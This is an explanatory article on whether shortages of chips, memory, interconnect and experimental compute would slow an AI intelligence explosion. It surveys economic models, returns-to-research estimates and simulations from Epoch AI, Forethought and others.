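# Would limits on memory, interconnect and other hardware slow an intelligence explosion?

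## What an intelligence explosion would need from hardware

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves very rapidly because AI systems do the work of improving it. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in every such activity could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do better again. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and it does not necessarily lead to an explosion. The research organisation Forethought argued in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that handing AI research to machines would speed up progress at first, but progress could slow again if each round of improvement helped the next too little.

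Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers often call these two levels artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI), and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) measures takeoff as the time between them. That time ranges from 72 years in its slowest scenario to less than half a year in its fastest. AGI arrives about 19.5 years earlier in the fastest scenario than in the slowest, and ASI about 91 years earlier. Both thresholds are illustrative points on an abstract scale of capability, so the figures are not forecasts, but they show how much takeoff speed depends on the strength of the feedback from AI self-improvement. Takeoff speed is also hard to forecast because, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, there is no historical precedent to fit a model to.

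AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the productivity gains as of September 2026 were too small to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

Whether hardware would slow an intelligence explosion is disputed. AI systems train and run on specialised chips, and the factories that make those chips take years to build, but software can improve without new factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes an explosion driven by software improvements alone, which could be especially rapid because manufacturing would not limit it. However, software researchers, whether human or AI, still need chips to test their ideas.

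### Speed, distance and reach

A hardware shortage could affect how fast progress is at its peak, how far it goes before leveling off, and how widely people can use the results.

Training a new leading model takes about three months by Forethought's estimate, which delays software research. The fewer chips a developer has, the longer each training run and test takes. Forethought measures the pace of progress by effective compute, which is physical computing capacity multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. As of early 2025, effective compute for training was doubling about every three months. Forethought considers a doubling every day or so, about a hundred times as fast, conceivable as a theoretical maximum.

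How far an intelligence explosion could go is a separate question from how fast it would be. On a fixed set of chips, software can improve only until the algorithms are close to the best possible ones. Forethought estimates, with large uncertainty, that there is room for about 12 orders of magnitude of improvement, a factor of a trillion. If the limit were much lower, the explosion might still be very fast until it got there. The two questions are linked, though, because a higher limit gives progress more time to accelerate.

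A developer might also have a superhuman model but too few chips to run it for more than a small part of the work people want done. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI's inputs and trends, estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that at the end of 2025 the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per second with a large open model. The low figure is for requests that include very long documents. Capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the available proxies for demand were growing about tenfold, although these proxies are rough and leave out the size of the models being used.

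### An AI chip and what surrounds it

An AI chip does an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia's H100 and its successors are the best-known examples; Google and Amazon design their own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) breaks such a chip down into three main components:

- The processor die, or logic die, is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the leading ones.
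- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies that sit right beside the processor, so that data reach it quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it.
- Advanced packaging joins the two. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processor and the memory stacks lie side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit in enough connections.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from roughly half of an AI chip's component costs in early 2024 to about two-thirds by late 2025. Since 2025 it has also been the component in shortest supply. TSMC and the memory makers depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Chip output therefore grows only as fast as the slowest stage of the supply chain, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains.

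Processors need a lot of fast memory to run a large AI model because they must store its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and read through them again for each token of an answer. Epoch AI's example is Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion weights. At half a byte each, they fill 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips can read its memory at 576 terabytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes just under 0.9 milliseconds. Because the model writes one token at a time, a thousand tokens take almost 0.9 seconds of reading, however fast the processors are.

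Several hundred users can share those passes, which makes the service affordable. But each user adds a KV cache, the stored intermediate results that the model rereads for every new token. In Epoch AI's example, with 8,000 tokens of input, the cache takes up roughly 265 megabytes per user. When the model first reads the input, it processes all the tokens together, and calculating speed is the limit.

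Chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit excludes memory and interconnect, so two stocks of chips with the same total can perform quite differently. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

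A single chip is of little use to a large model. Interconnect, the wiring that moves data between processor and memory, between chips and between racks, lets thousands of chips work on one job. The chips also need network switches, ordinary host processors, storage, cooling, power delivery, a building and land, which Epoch AI leaves out of its figures for the cost of making chips. Each chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much as the chips inside it. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak electricity demand of New York State.

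According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Bigger sites make it easier to train more capable models.

### What the compute is for

Compute, the calculating capacity of all these chips, has three main uses: training models, running experiments to find out which ideas are worth putting into the next model, and inference, which means running a finished model to produce the answers that users see.

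Final training runs took a minority of research and development compute spending at the three AI companies compared in Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on the final runs behind its released models. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation and models that were never released. Spending figures probably overstate experiments' share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often between tests than during a final run. OpenAI's total compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and development and inference (running models), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

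An automated researcher is a running model that thinks by producing tokens, so the size of an artificial research staff depends on how much compute its owner gives to inference. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gave a rough estimate in October 2025 that OpenAI had around 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for about 19 trillion tokens a day. That equals the work of 80 million people if a model's token is worth as much as a token of human thought, or 2.4 to 24 million people based on how many tokens GPT-5 needed for programming tasks of known length.

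Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and it covers only the tasks that AI could already do. The interval is too wide for the middle figure to mean much, but even the low end is far above the roughly 10,000 people the leading AI companies employed. A year later, Jason Li and Lynette Bye, writing for Epoch AI, argued that the compute under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

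So research labour might become plentiful while the compute needed to test ideas stayed scarce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that writers on the subject most often take "compute" to mean training compute, but a shortage of compute for experiments could also hold research up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes three uses of compute. Inference compute and experimental compute both go into finding better algorithms, while training compute goes into turning those algorithms into a capable model. A shortage of any of the three could become the bottleneck.

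A developer can move chips from one use to another, but only up to a point. If half of its compute serves customers and the other half goes to research, moving all of it to research doubles research compute once and gives up the revenue that pays for the chips. Within research, chips that are running automated researchers are not available for experiments.

How much compute would limit an intelligence explosion depends on the size of the experiments needed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, argues that if progress requires tests near the scale of the largest training runs, compute may remain a binding limit even after AI has taken over the thinking, but that it may not if researchers can learn enough from small tests.

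Some obstacles to an intelligence explosion are unrelated to hardware. Adding researchers helps only to the extent that they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* is about this limit. If progress were slower than the number of artificial researchers would suggest, hardware would not necessarily be the cause.

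### Stock and flow

A limit on chip supply limits the flow of chips, which is the number that factories add each year. People arguing about scarce hardware can easily confuse this with the stock, which is all the chips in existence.

If chip output stopped rising, the stock of AI compute would still grow, but by a smaller percentage each year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The stock had tripled during that year, so about 13 million of these were new. If yearly output had then stayed at 13 million, the stock would still have grown by 67% in 2026 (to about 33 million), 40% in 2027 (to about 47 million) and 29% in 2028.

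Freezing spending would slow growth less than freezing output, because newer chips give more computing for the money. Epoch AI estimates that computing per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year. At that rate, flat spending would have raised the stock of computing by about 87% in 2026 and 60% in 2027.

Neither freeze happened. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If the 2.5-fold pace held through 2026, chipmakers would add about 33 million H100-equivalents that year, as many as the total stock would be at the end of the year if output had been frozen.

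All of these figures are estimates, and they count chips on delivery, before installation. If chips enter use one quarter after sale, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in use at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if the lag is two quarters. The totals also don't subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference while the stock is growing so fast that most of it is new.

A single developer can grow faster than the world's supply of compute by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's median estimates give the five leading American developers a total of about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If chips took three months to install, that was less than half of those in operation. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's stock triples. They would hold 40% after two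 and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow little faster than chip production allowed. Supply chain shortages might therefore take some years to affect the research budgets of the companies closest to automating AI research.

Writers on the subject hold three main views. One is that an intelligence explosion could go no faster than people can build chips, memory and power plants. Another is that software can advance fast on existing chips. The third is that AI would speed up the supply of hardware itself, through better chip design and automated factories. They disagree about how scarce memory, interconnect, factories and power are, how far better algorithms reduce the need for them, whether AI research can advance without more compute, and what the acceleration measured in 2026 shows.

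## The view that hardware supply sets the pace

Machine learning researchers can rarely tell in advance whether a change to a model's design, data or training method will help, so they train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the two. Every comparison uses compute, so on a fixed stock of chips, more researchers would add very little beyond some point.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ultimately doubts this view, but presents it through an exchange between a sceptic and an advocate of a software intelligence explosion. The advocate grants that researchers will eventually get all they can out of a fixed stock of chips. Progress would then stop accelerating, but it might remain very fast. The sceptic replies that it would slow down, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and later ones take more experiments.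 Once nobody can use the chips any better, running more experiments requires more chips.

This argument is stronger if the experiments have to be large. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed the literature on past algorithmic advances and ran some small tests of its own. The team reported that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply have scaled them up from smaller versions.

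*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI systems can speed up progress on their own, without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. On the hardware view, this state would either never arrive or not last long.

### The ceiling on research speed

Economists have a more precise version of the argument, built on a formula for how two inputs combine to produce an output. Applied to AI research, the formula is:

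Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute and L is research labour, both human and artificial. All three are set to 1 today. The weight α can be thought of as the share of research tasks that compute performs, and 1 − α as the share that labour performs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input replaces the other. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour, a developer minimising its costs raises its ratio of labour to compute by σ%. Because σ is the same at every mix of inputs, economists call the formula a constant-elasticity production function.

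When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit. The formula then reduces to α^(1/ρ) × K, which equals (1/α)^(σ/(1−σ)) × K. With equal weights (α = ½) and today's compute (K = 1), the pace of progress can never exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times today's, however many researchers there are and however quickly they think.

This ceiling is very sensitive to σ. The table shows the pace of software progress, as a multiple of today's, for three amounts of research labour with compute held at today's level. The middle values of σ are rounded from 5/7, 5/6 and 10/11.

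| σ | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | about 6 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

Whether σ is 0.83 or 1 makes little difference with a hundred times the labour, but about a fortyfold difference with a million times. A hardware ceiling could therefore exist but have little effect early in an intelligence explosion. If σ is closer to 0.5, however, developers would reach the ceiling almost at once.

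The ceiling is also proportional to K, so doubling research compute doubles the highest possible pace of software progress. Hardware could set the pace in the most literal sense here, because a developer with more artificial researchers than it can use could speed up only as fast as it added chips. But the ceiling would keep rising for as long as chip supply did. At σ = 0.71, tripling research compute would raise it from about 6 to about 17 times today's pace.

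Equal weights are only a convenient assumption. At σ = 0.7, the ceiling is about 5 with equal weights, but 13 if compute has a weight of one third and 2.6 if it has a weight of two thirds. For a developer that divides its research budget efficiently, the weight of compute today equals its share of that budget. Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* in February 2026 that compute makes up most of AI companies' expenses. Those expenses include serving customers, but if research budgets are divided similarly, the true ceilings are lower than those in the table.

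### Epoch AI's estimate from manufacturing

In March 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used this reasoning to argue that a software intelligence explosion was unlikely. Their Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, starts from Epoch AI's earlier estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find in several fields of software. Those estimates would make a software intelligence explosion about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input to research. Erdil and Barnett thought effort was probably not the only input, because research also needs data from experiments.

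Erdil and Barnett had no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they looked at other industries. In 2014, the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing was 0.7. According to Erdil and Barnett, a value that low would stop a software intelligence explosion before software became ten times as efficient.

They don't show how they got this figure, but a simple calculation gives a similar one. Suppose ideas get harder to find at the rate that makes an explosion as likely as not. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency then doubles the research effort needed for the next percentage gain. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, unlimited labour on today's chips would start at about five times today's pace. The pace would fall to two and a half times today's once efficiency had doubled, and to today's once efficiency had risen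 fivefold, and it would keep falling after that. If today's pace is a threefold gain per year, the fivefold rise would take about nine months.

So even on these pessimistic assumptions, software efficiency would rise more than sixfold in the first year. But after two and a half years, it would be no higher than if it had kept tripling every year, as it has while developers were steadily adding people and chips.

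Erdil and Barnett give another reason to think that labour and compute are complements, each of limited use without the other. Among the fields of software for which Epoch AI has data, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that it doesn't show how far clever researchers could do without them.

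Their other reason is that software libraries, AI coding tools and laboratory equipment have already automated large parts of research in many fields without setting off an explosion of scientific progress. The gains were modest, as one would expect if research tasks depend heavily on one another and the tasks left to people slow the rest. This history is evidence about how research tasks depend on one another, but it has little direct bearing on whether thinking can replace experiments.

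The manufacturing figure is also weak evidence about AI research. Forethought reports that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, or σ from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, the ceiling could be anywhere from about 2 to about 100 times today's pace. A ceiling at the low end would rule out a software-driven intelligence explosion, while one at the high end would barely limit it. Forethought also doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu have since tried to estimate σ from data on four AI companies.

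Erdil and Barnett themselves describe the evidence as low in quality. They accept that σ could be 1 or higher in AI research, in which case there would be no ceiling. They conclude that because inputs are complements in the industries economists have measured, people should treat a software intelligence explosion as unlikely until there is better evidence for it.

Erdil and Barnett do expect AI to transform the economy. Once software progress ran into the compute limit, further progress would require manufacturing more chips. AI could speed that up only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in the industries that supply the chipmakers too. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI to accelerate progress mainly by doing ordinary jobs across the economy, in what they call a "general automation explosion". Economic growth might eventually be at least ten times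 as fast as today.

To support this, they point out that formal research has contributed less to past growth than people tend to assume. They estimate that private and public research together account for only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, while about half came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings.

### Running the finished system

A shortage of chips could also cause delays after the research is done, if a developer knows how to build a more capable system but doesn't have the hardware to run it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* has a simple model of this.

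In the model, developers can deploy a system only if the available infrastructure, including power, cooling and networking, can support at least as much effective compute as the system requires. The compute required grows exponentially as capability rises.

Physical headroom, F, is the ratio of available compute to the compute AGI requires at the moment when software alone would have made AGI possible. An F of 8 means there is eight times as much compute as AGI requires. If F is below 1, AGI has to wait for more hardware. Q is the ratio of the compute ASI requires to the compute AGI requires. For illustration, the paper assumes that Q is 100 and that physical compute grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28% annually.

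The paper applies these numbers to a scenario in which software alone would take 11.8 years to get from AGI to ASI. With a headroom of 8, there is enough hardware throughout. With a headroom of 2, the model's equations imply that hardware runs short between AGI and ASI and delays ASI by almost four years. With a headroom of 0.75, AGI comes more than a year late and ASI almost eight years late.

The paper's assumed growth rate of 28% a year is far below what chipmakers have achieved recently. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that pace, a hundredfold increase would take about four years, compared with more than 18 years at 28%.

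The next table shows the time from AGI to ASI, in years, calculated from the model's equations for both growth rates. It covers the scenario just described and the paper's fastest one, in which software alone would take 0.45 years.

| Software alone | Growth of physical compute | F = 8 | F = 2 | F = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8 years | 28% a year | 11.8 | 15.6 | 18.4 |
| 11.8 years | 3.3-fold a year | 11.8 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
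| 0.45 years | 28% a year | 10.1 | 15.6 | 18.4 |
| 0.45 years | 3.3-fold a year | 2.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The faster software improves, the more the hardware limit matters. If compute kept growing at its recent pace, the limit would barely affect a slow takeoff. (The 11.6 in the second row is slightly lower only because AGI arrives three months late while ASI arrives on time.) In a fast takeoff, though, going from AGI to ASI would take two to four years instead of less than six months, because chip production can't grow a hundredfold in half a year.

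These results depend heavily on Q. If ASI required only ten times as much compute as AGI, a developer with a headroom of 8 would lose no time even in the fastest scenario. Better algorithms can reduce the compute a given capability requires, so choosing Q means guessing how much of the extra demand they would offset. Hardware growth may also slow. If total capacity grew only 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of new capacity, a hundredfold increase would take five years.

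The model also keeps deployment separate from research. Scarce hardware limits which systems developers can run, but the software behind those systems keeps improving on schedule. The paper notes that compute can also strengthen or speed up research, but deliberately leaves this effect out. In practice, a system that nobody can run can't help design its successor, so a real shortage would probably cause longer delays than those in the model.

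### The time each round takes

Hardware also affects how long each round of self-improvement takes, which Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the generation time. In some models of an intelligence explosion, growth approaches infinity by a fixed date. The paper shows that this requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. Even if it doesn't shrink that way, growth could still be faster than exponential.

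*Recursive Criticality* reaches a similar limit. Its reproduction number, R, is roughly how much further improvement each improvement leads to, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research. If R is 2, a small gain doubles with every trip around the loop. More research effort can bring growth closer to one doubling per trip, but no faster. The paper's loop takes half a year, so the gain could double at most twice a year. In general, the maximum growth rate is the natural logarithm of R divided by the length of the loop.

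Chips only partly determine the length of the loop. Developers can shorten a training run by adding chips or making the run smaller, but evaluating and deploying a new model also take time, however much hardware there is.

### Who holds the view, and with what odds

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has become less sceptical since the 2025 essay. According to Metacast's episode description for *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an interview from that year, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu did not think an intelligence explosion was plausible and had timelines of 2045 or later. By November 2026, Erdil had a median date of 2040 for full automation and gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. These figures are from Patel's (2026) summary of *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel hosted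 between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the discussion itself, Erdil put the chance at 10–20% over the next three years.

Kokotajlo put the probability that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027 slightly above 50%, and thought progress would then probably accelerate a great deal. The two did not consider the gap between their probabilities huge, and agreed that even the lower one was high enough to require a serious plan.

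Erdil traced most of the disagreement to how likely a software intelligence explosion is to continue for many orders of magnitude. Erdil gave this low odds, arguing that the available evidence is too thin to justify much confidence. That doubt doesn't depend on any view about how fast factories can make chips.

Erdil says such an explosion might deliver something like ten years of progress in six months, which is 20 times the normal pace. In the equal-weights version of the production function, no amount of labour can reach that pace with fixed compute if σ is below 0.81. The manufacturing estimate of 0.7 would rule it out, but the highest estimates from the wider economy would not.

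Forethought's odds are similar, even though it finds the ceiling argument much less convincing. In 2025 it gave a very tentative 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by a factor of 100,000 or more in under a year without additional hardware. It also said it was hard to know whether it really disagreed with Epoch AI's conclusion. Forethought and Patel define an explosion differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

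Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, is another prominent sceptic. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expected AI to keep improving very quickly by the standards of other technologies, but saw no sign of runaway acceleration, and acknowledged that better data might prove this wrong. The post appeared in September 2026, before METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic.

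*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes Naam's case in four arguments, only one of which involves compute. That argument is that, because of diminishing returns, faster progress would take exponentially more compute and money. A sudden abundance of chips would not rebut the other three, which are that AI can still automate only short pieces of AI research, that each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the one before, and that progress had not yet accelerated.

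Smith also describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress required more research spending. They concluded from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This supports the second half of the sceptic's argument, about diminishing returns, but doesn't show that compute is the input that would run out.

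Some sceptics expect limited benefit from extra hardware. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert argues that AI models will become central to developing their successors, but that friction will prevent an intelligence explosion. As developers put more compute and AI agents on a problem, more of the work gets lost or repeated. If Lambert is right, progress could level off while chips were still plentiful.

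Two METR researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reviewed the possible obstacles in a July 2026 note (METR 2026). They wrote that a shortage of data, or of compute for any of its uses, could cause an acceleration to fizzle out. They did not find the evidence for any such bottleneck overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

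## The view that software can advance fast on fixed hardware

Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then look for still better algorithms. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the case for this loop in a March 2025 piece for Forethought. They define software as everything except the chips and the money spent on them: model designs, training methods, data, prompting, and the code that lets models use tools or work in teams.

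Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that a company with enough chips to train a leading model in early 2025 could then have used them to run hundreds of thousands of copies. Once such copies could do all the research, software efficiency might double every month or two, compared with about every six months in early 2025. Progress after that is harder to predict, because each further improvement takes more work to find.

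### When the loop speeds up

Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, progress slows, because the two researchers need three months to write six papers and the four researchers after them need four and a half months to write eighteen. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half and the third just over a month. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months.

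Progress keeps a constant pace if each doubling of software takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before, because the number of researchers doubles too. Eth and Davidson express this with r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so the loop accelerates only if r is above 1. The value of r is about 0.63 in the example that slows down and about 1.7 in the one that speeds up.

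Progress can still be fast for a while if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in ten months before tailing off. If r is 3 instead, the first 30-fold gain takes about ten weeks and the next one about a week.

### Estimates of the returns

AI systems do not yet do all AI research, so Eth and Davidson estimate r from human research. They compare how fast software efficiency has grown with how fast the number of researchers has grown. The best data are on image recognition, where Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Its median estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that trial-and-error learning needs, and 3.5 for programs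 that solve logic problems.

Eth and Davidson think r is higher for AI as a whole, because efficiency measurements leave out new capabilities and the gains from work done after the main training run. Their best guess is 1 to 4. Davidson earlier estimated r at about 5 for AI chips, so a figure in this range would not be unusual for computing.

The number of researchers is only a rough measure of research effort, since their average ability may have changed. The image recognition data also describe the computing resources needed to train a model, but the number of automated researchers that fit on the chips depends on the resources needed to run it.

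A bigger problem is that compute was growing throughout the period. Researchers could run more experiments every year, and each new scale of hardware let them make easy discoveries that had not been possible before. On fixed chips, they would have no new scales to explore, and they could run more experiments only as better algorithms reduced the compute each one needed. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their range to 0.5–2, which leaves open whether the loop would speed up.

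The time needed to train each new model could also slow the loop. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model more powerful. They expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

### A simulation with constant compute

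Davidson and Tom Houlden turned this argument into a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. From then on, the company's compute stays constant. The growth rate of software, g, is:

g = constant × L^(λα) × C^(λ(1 − α)) × S^(−β)

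S is the level of software, L is research labour and C is compute for experiments. L rises in proportion to S because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The exponent α is the weight of labour, not of compute. The exponent λ is below 1 because people or AI systems working in parallel duplicate some work, and β reflects how quickly improvements get harder to find. r equals λα/β. The median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, which makes r 1.2.

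The formula sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, to exactly 1, so it has no ceiling on research speed. The simulation therefore shows what could happen if the hardware view's main argument were wrong, but is not evidence that it is.

Davidson and Houlden reach 1.2 by adjusting the image recognition estimate step by step:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
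| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Gains made after the main training run | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. The first adjustment assumes that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings in the number of researchers. If it were worth only one, r would be 0.6.

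The reduction for fixed compute also looks small. If compute for experiments had grown only as fast as the number of researchers, then under the simulation's own formula, with labour and compute weighted equally, half of past progress would be due to compute, and r would have to fall by half. Davidson and Houlden reduce it by only a quarter, partly because they think the most important experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, and growing compute has not let developers run more of those. Halving r at this step would give a final value of about 0.8. They allow for such errors by drawing r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that it starts above 1.

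The other important input is how much the new AI workforce speeds up software progress on the first day. Davidson and Houlden cite five AI researchers, whose answers imply a speed-up of 10 times when they were asked directly and 28 times when they were asked about each source of the gain separately. The simulation's formula gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, because they expected earlier AI systems to have already made some of the easy gains.

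They also assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from compute, so six years' worth of software progress counts as three years of AI progress. Davidson gave the same split in a 2023 talk, *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, and called it a guess.

The simulation gives about a 60% chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year would be impossible without a major change in how AI works. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact figures.

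With every input at its median, the equations give a little over four years of progress in the first year. An eightfold speed-up of software would give four years of progress even if the speed-up never increased. The pace rises by only about 30% before worsening returns bring it down, so in this case nearly all of the gain comes from the initial jump in research labour rather than from the feedback loop. Much faster progress would require a higher r, a larger initial speed-up or both.

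The 60% figure therefore depends heavily on σ. To make three years of progress in one year, software must advance at an average of six times its recent pace. If σ were 0.7, as in US manufacturing, the ceiling with equal weights would be about five times that pace, so three years of progress in one would be impossible on fixed hardware.

Davidson and Houlden also tested a version in which developers have to retrain their models from scratch. Whenever the pace of progress doubles, training time has to halve, which uses up one doubling of software. This hardly changes the probabilities. In another version, AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before full automation. The chance of more than three years of progress in one year stays at about 60%, but the chance of more than ten years rises to about 30%, largely because this version starts further from the limits of software and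 with a higher r.

### How far efficiency could rise

In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit of what a fixed set of chips can do. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach that limit. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns could worsen much sooner, or hold up until software is close to the limit.

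They place the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of the first fully automated researchers, using the human brain as an intermediate point. A person's lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24 arithmetic operations, while training the first such AI system might take 10^28. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a gain of four orders of magnitude, which they widen to a range of two to six. They add another four to ten for improvements on the brain, such as better teaching material, better learning rules and direct sharing of thoughts between copies.

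The largest item in the second part is the amount of data the brain receives. Under Chinchilla scaling, a rule derived from experiments on language models, training should use about 20 tokens of data for each adjustable weight. The brain has around 10^14 synapses but receives only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, assuming one per second. If the rule applied to brains, a much smaller brain with much more experience could learn to perform equally well with about 30,000 times less computation.

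James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts this estimate. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson, uses the example of an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. Tillman's doubt is reasonable because the experiments behind the rule involved nothing like a brain, which has 100,000 synapses for every piece of data.

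Without this item, the bottom of the range would fall from six orders of magnitude to five. The top might fall from 16 to about 12, depending on how one treats the four orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden had already subtracted for possible double-counting. This would have little effect on the 60% figure, since three years of AI progress corresponds to only about three orders of magnitude. It would reduce the 20% figure more, because ten years of progress is possible only if the limit is at least ten orders of magnitude away.

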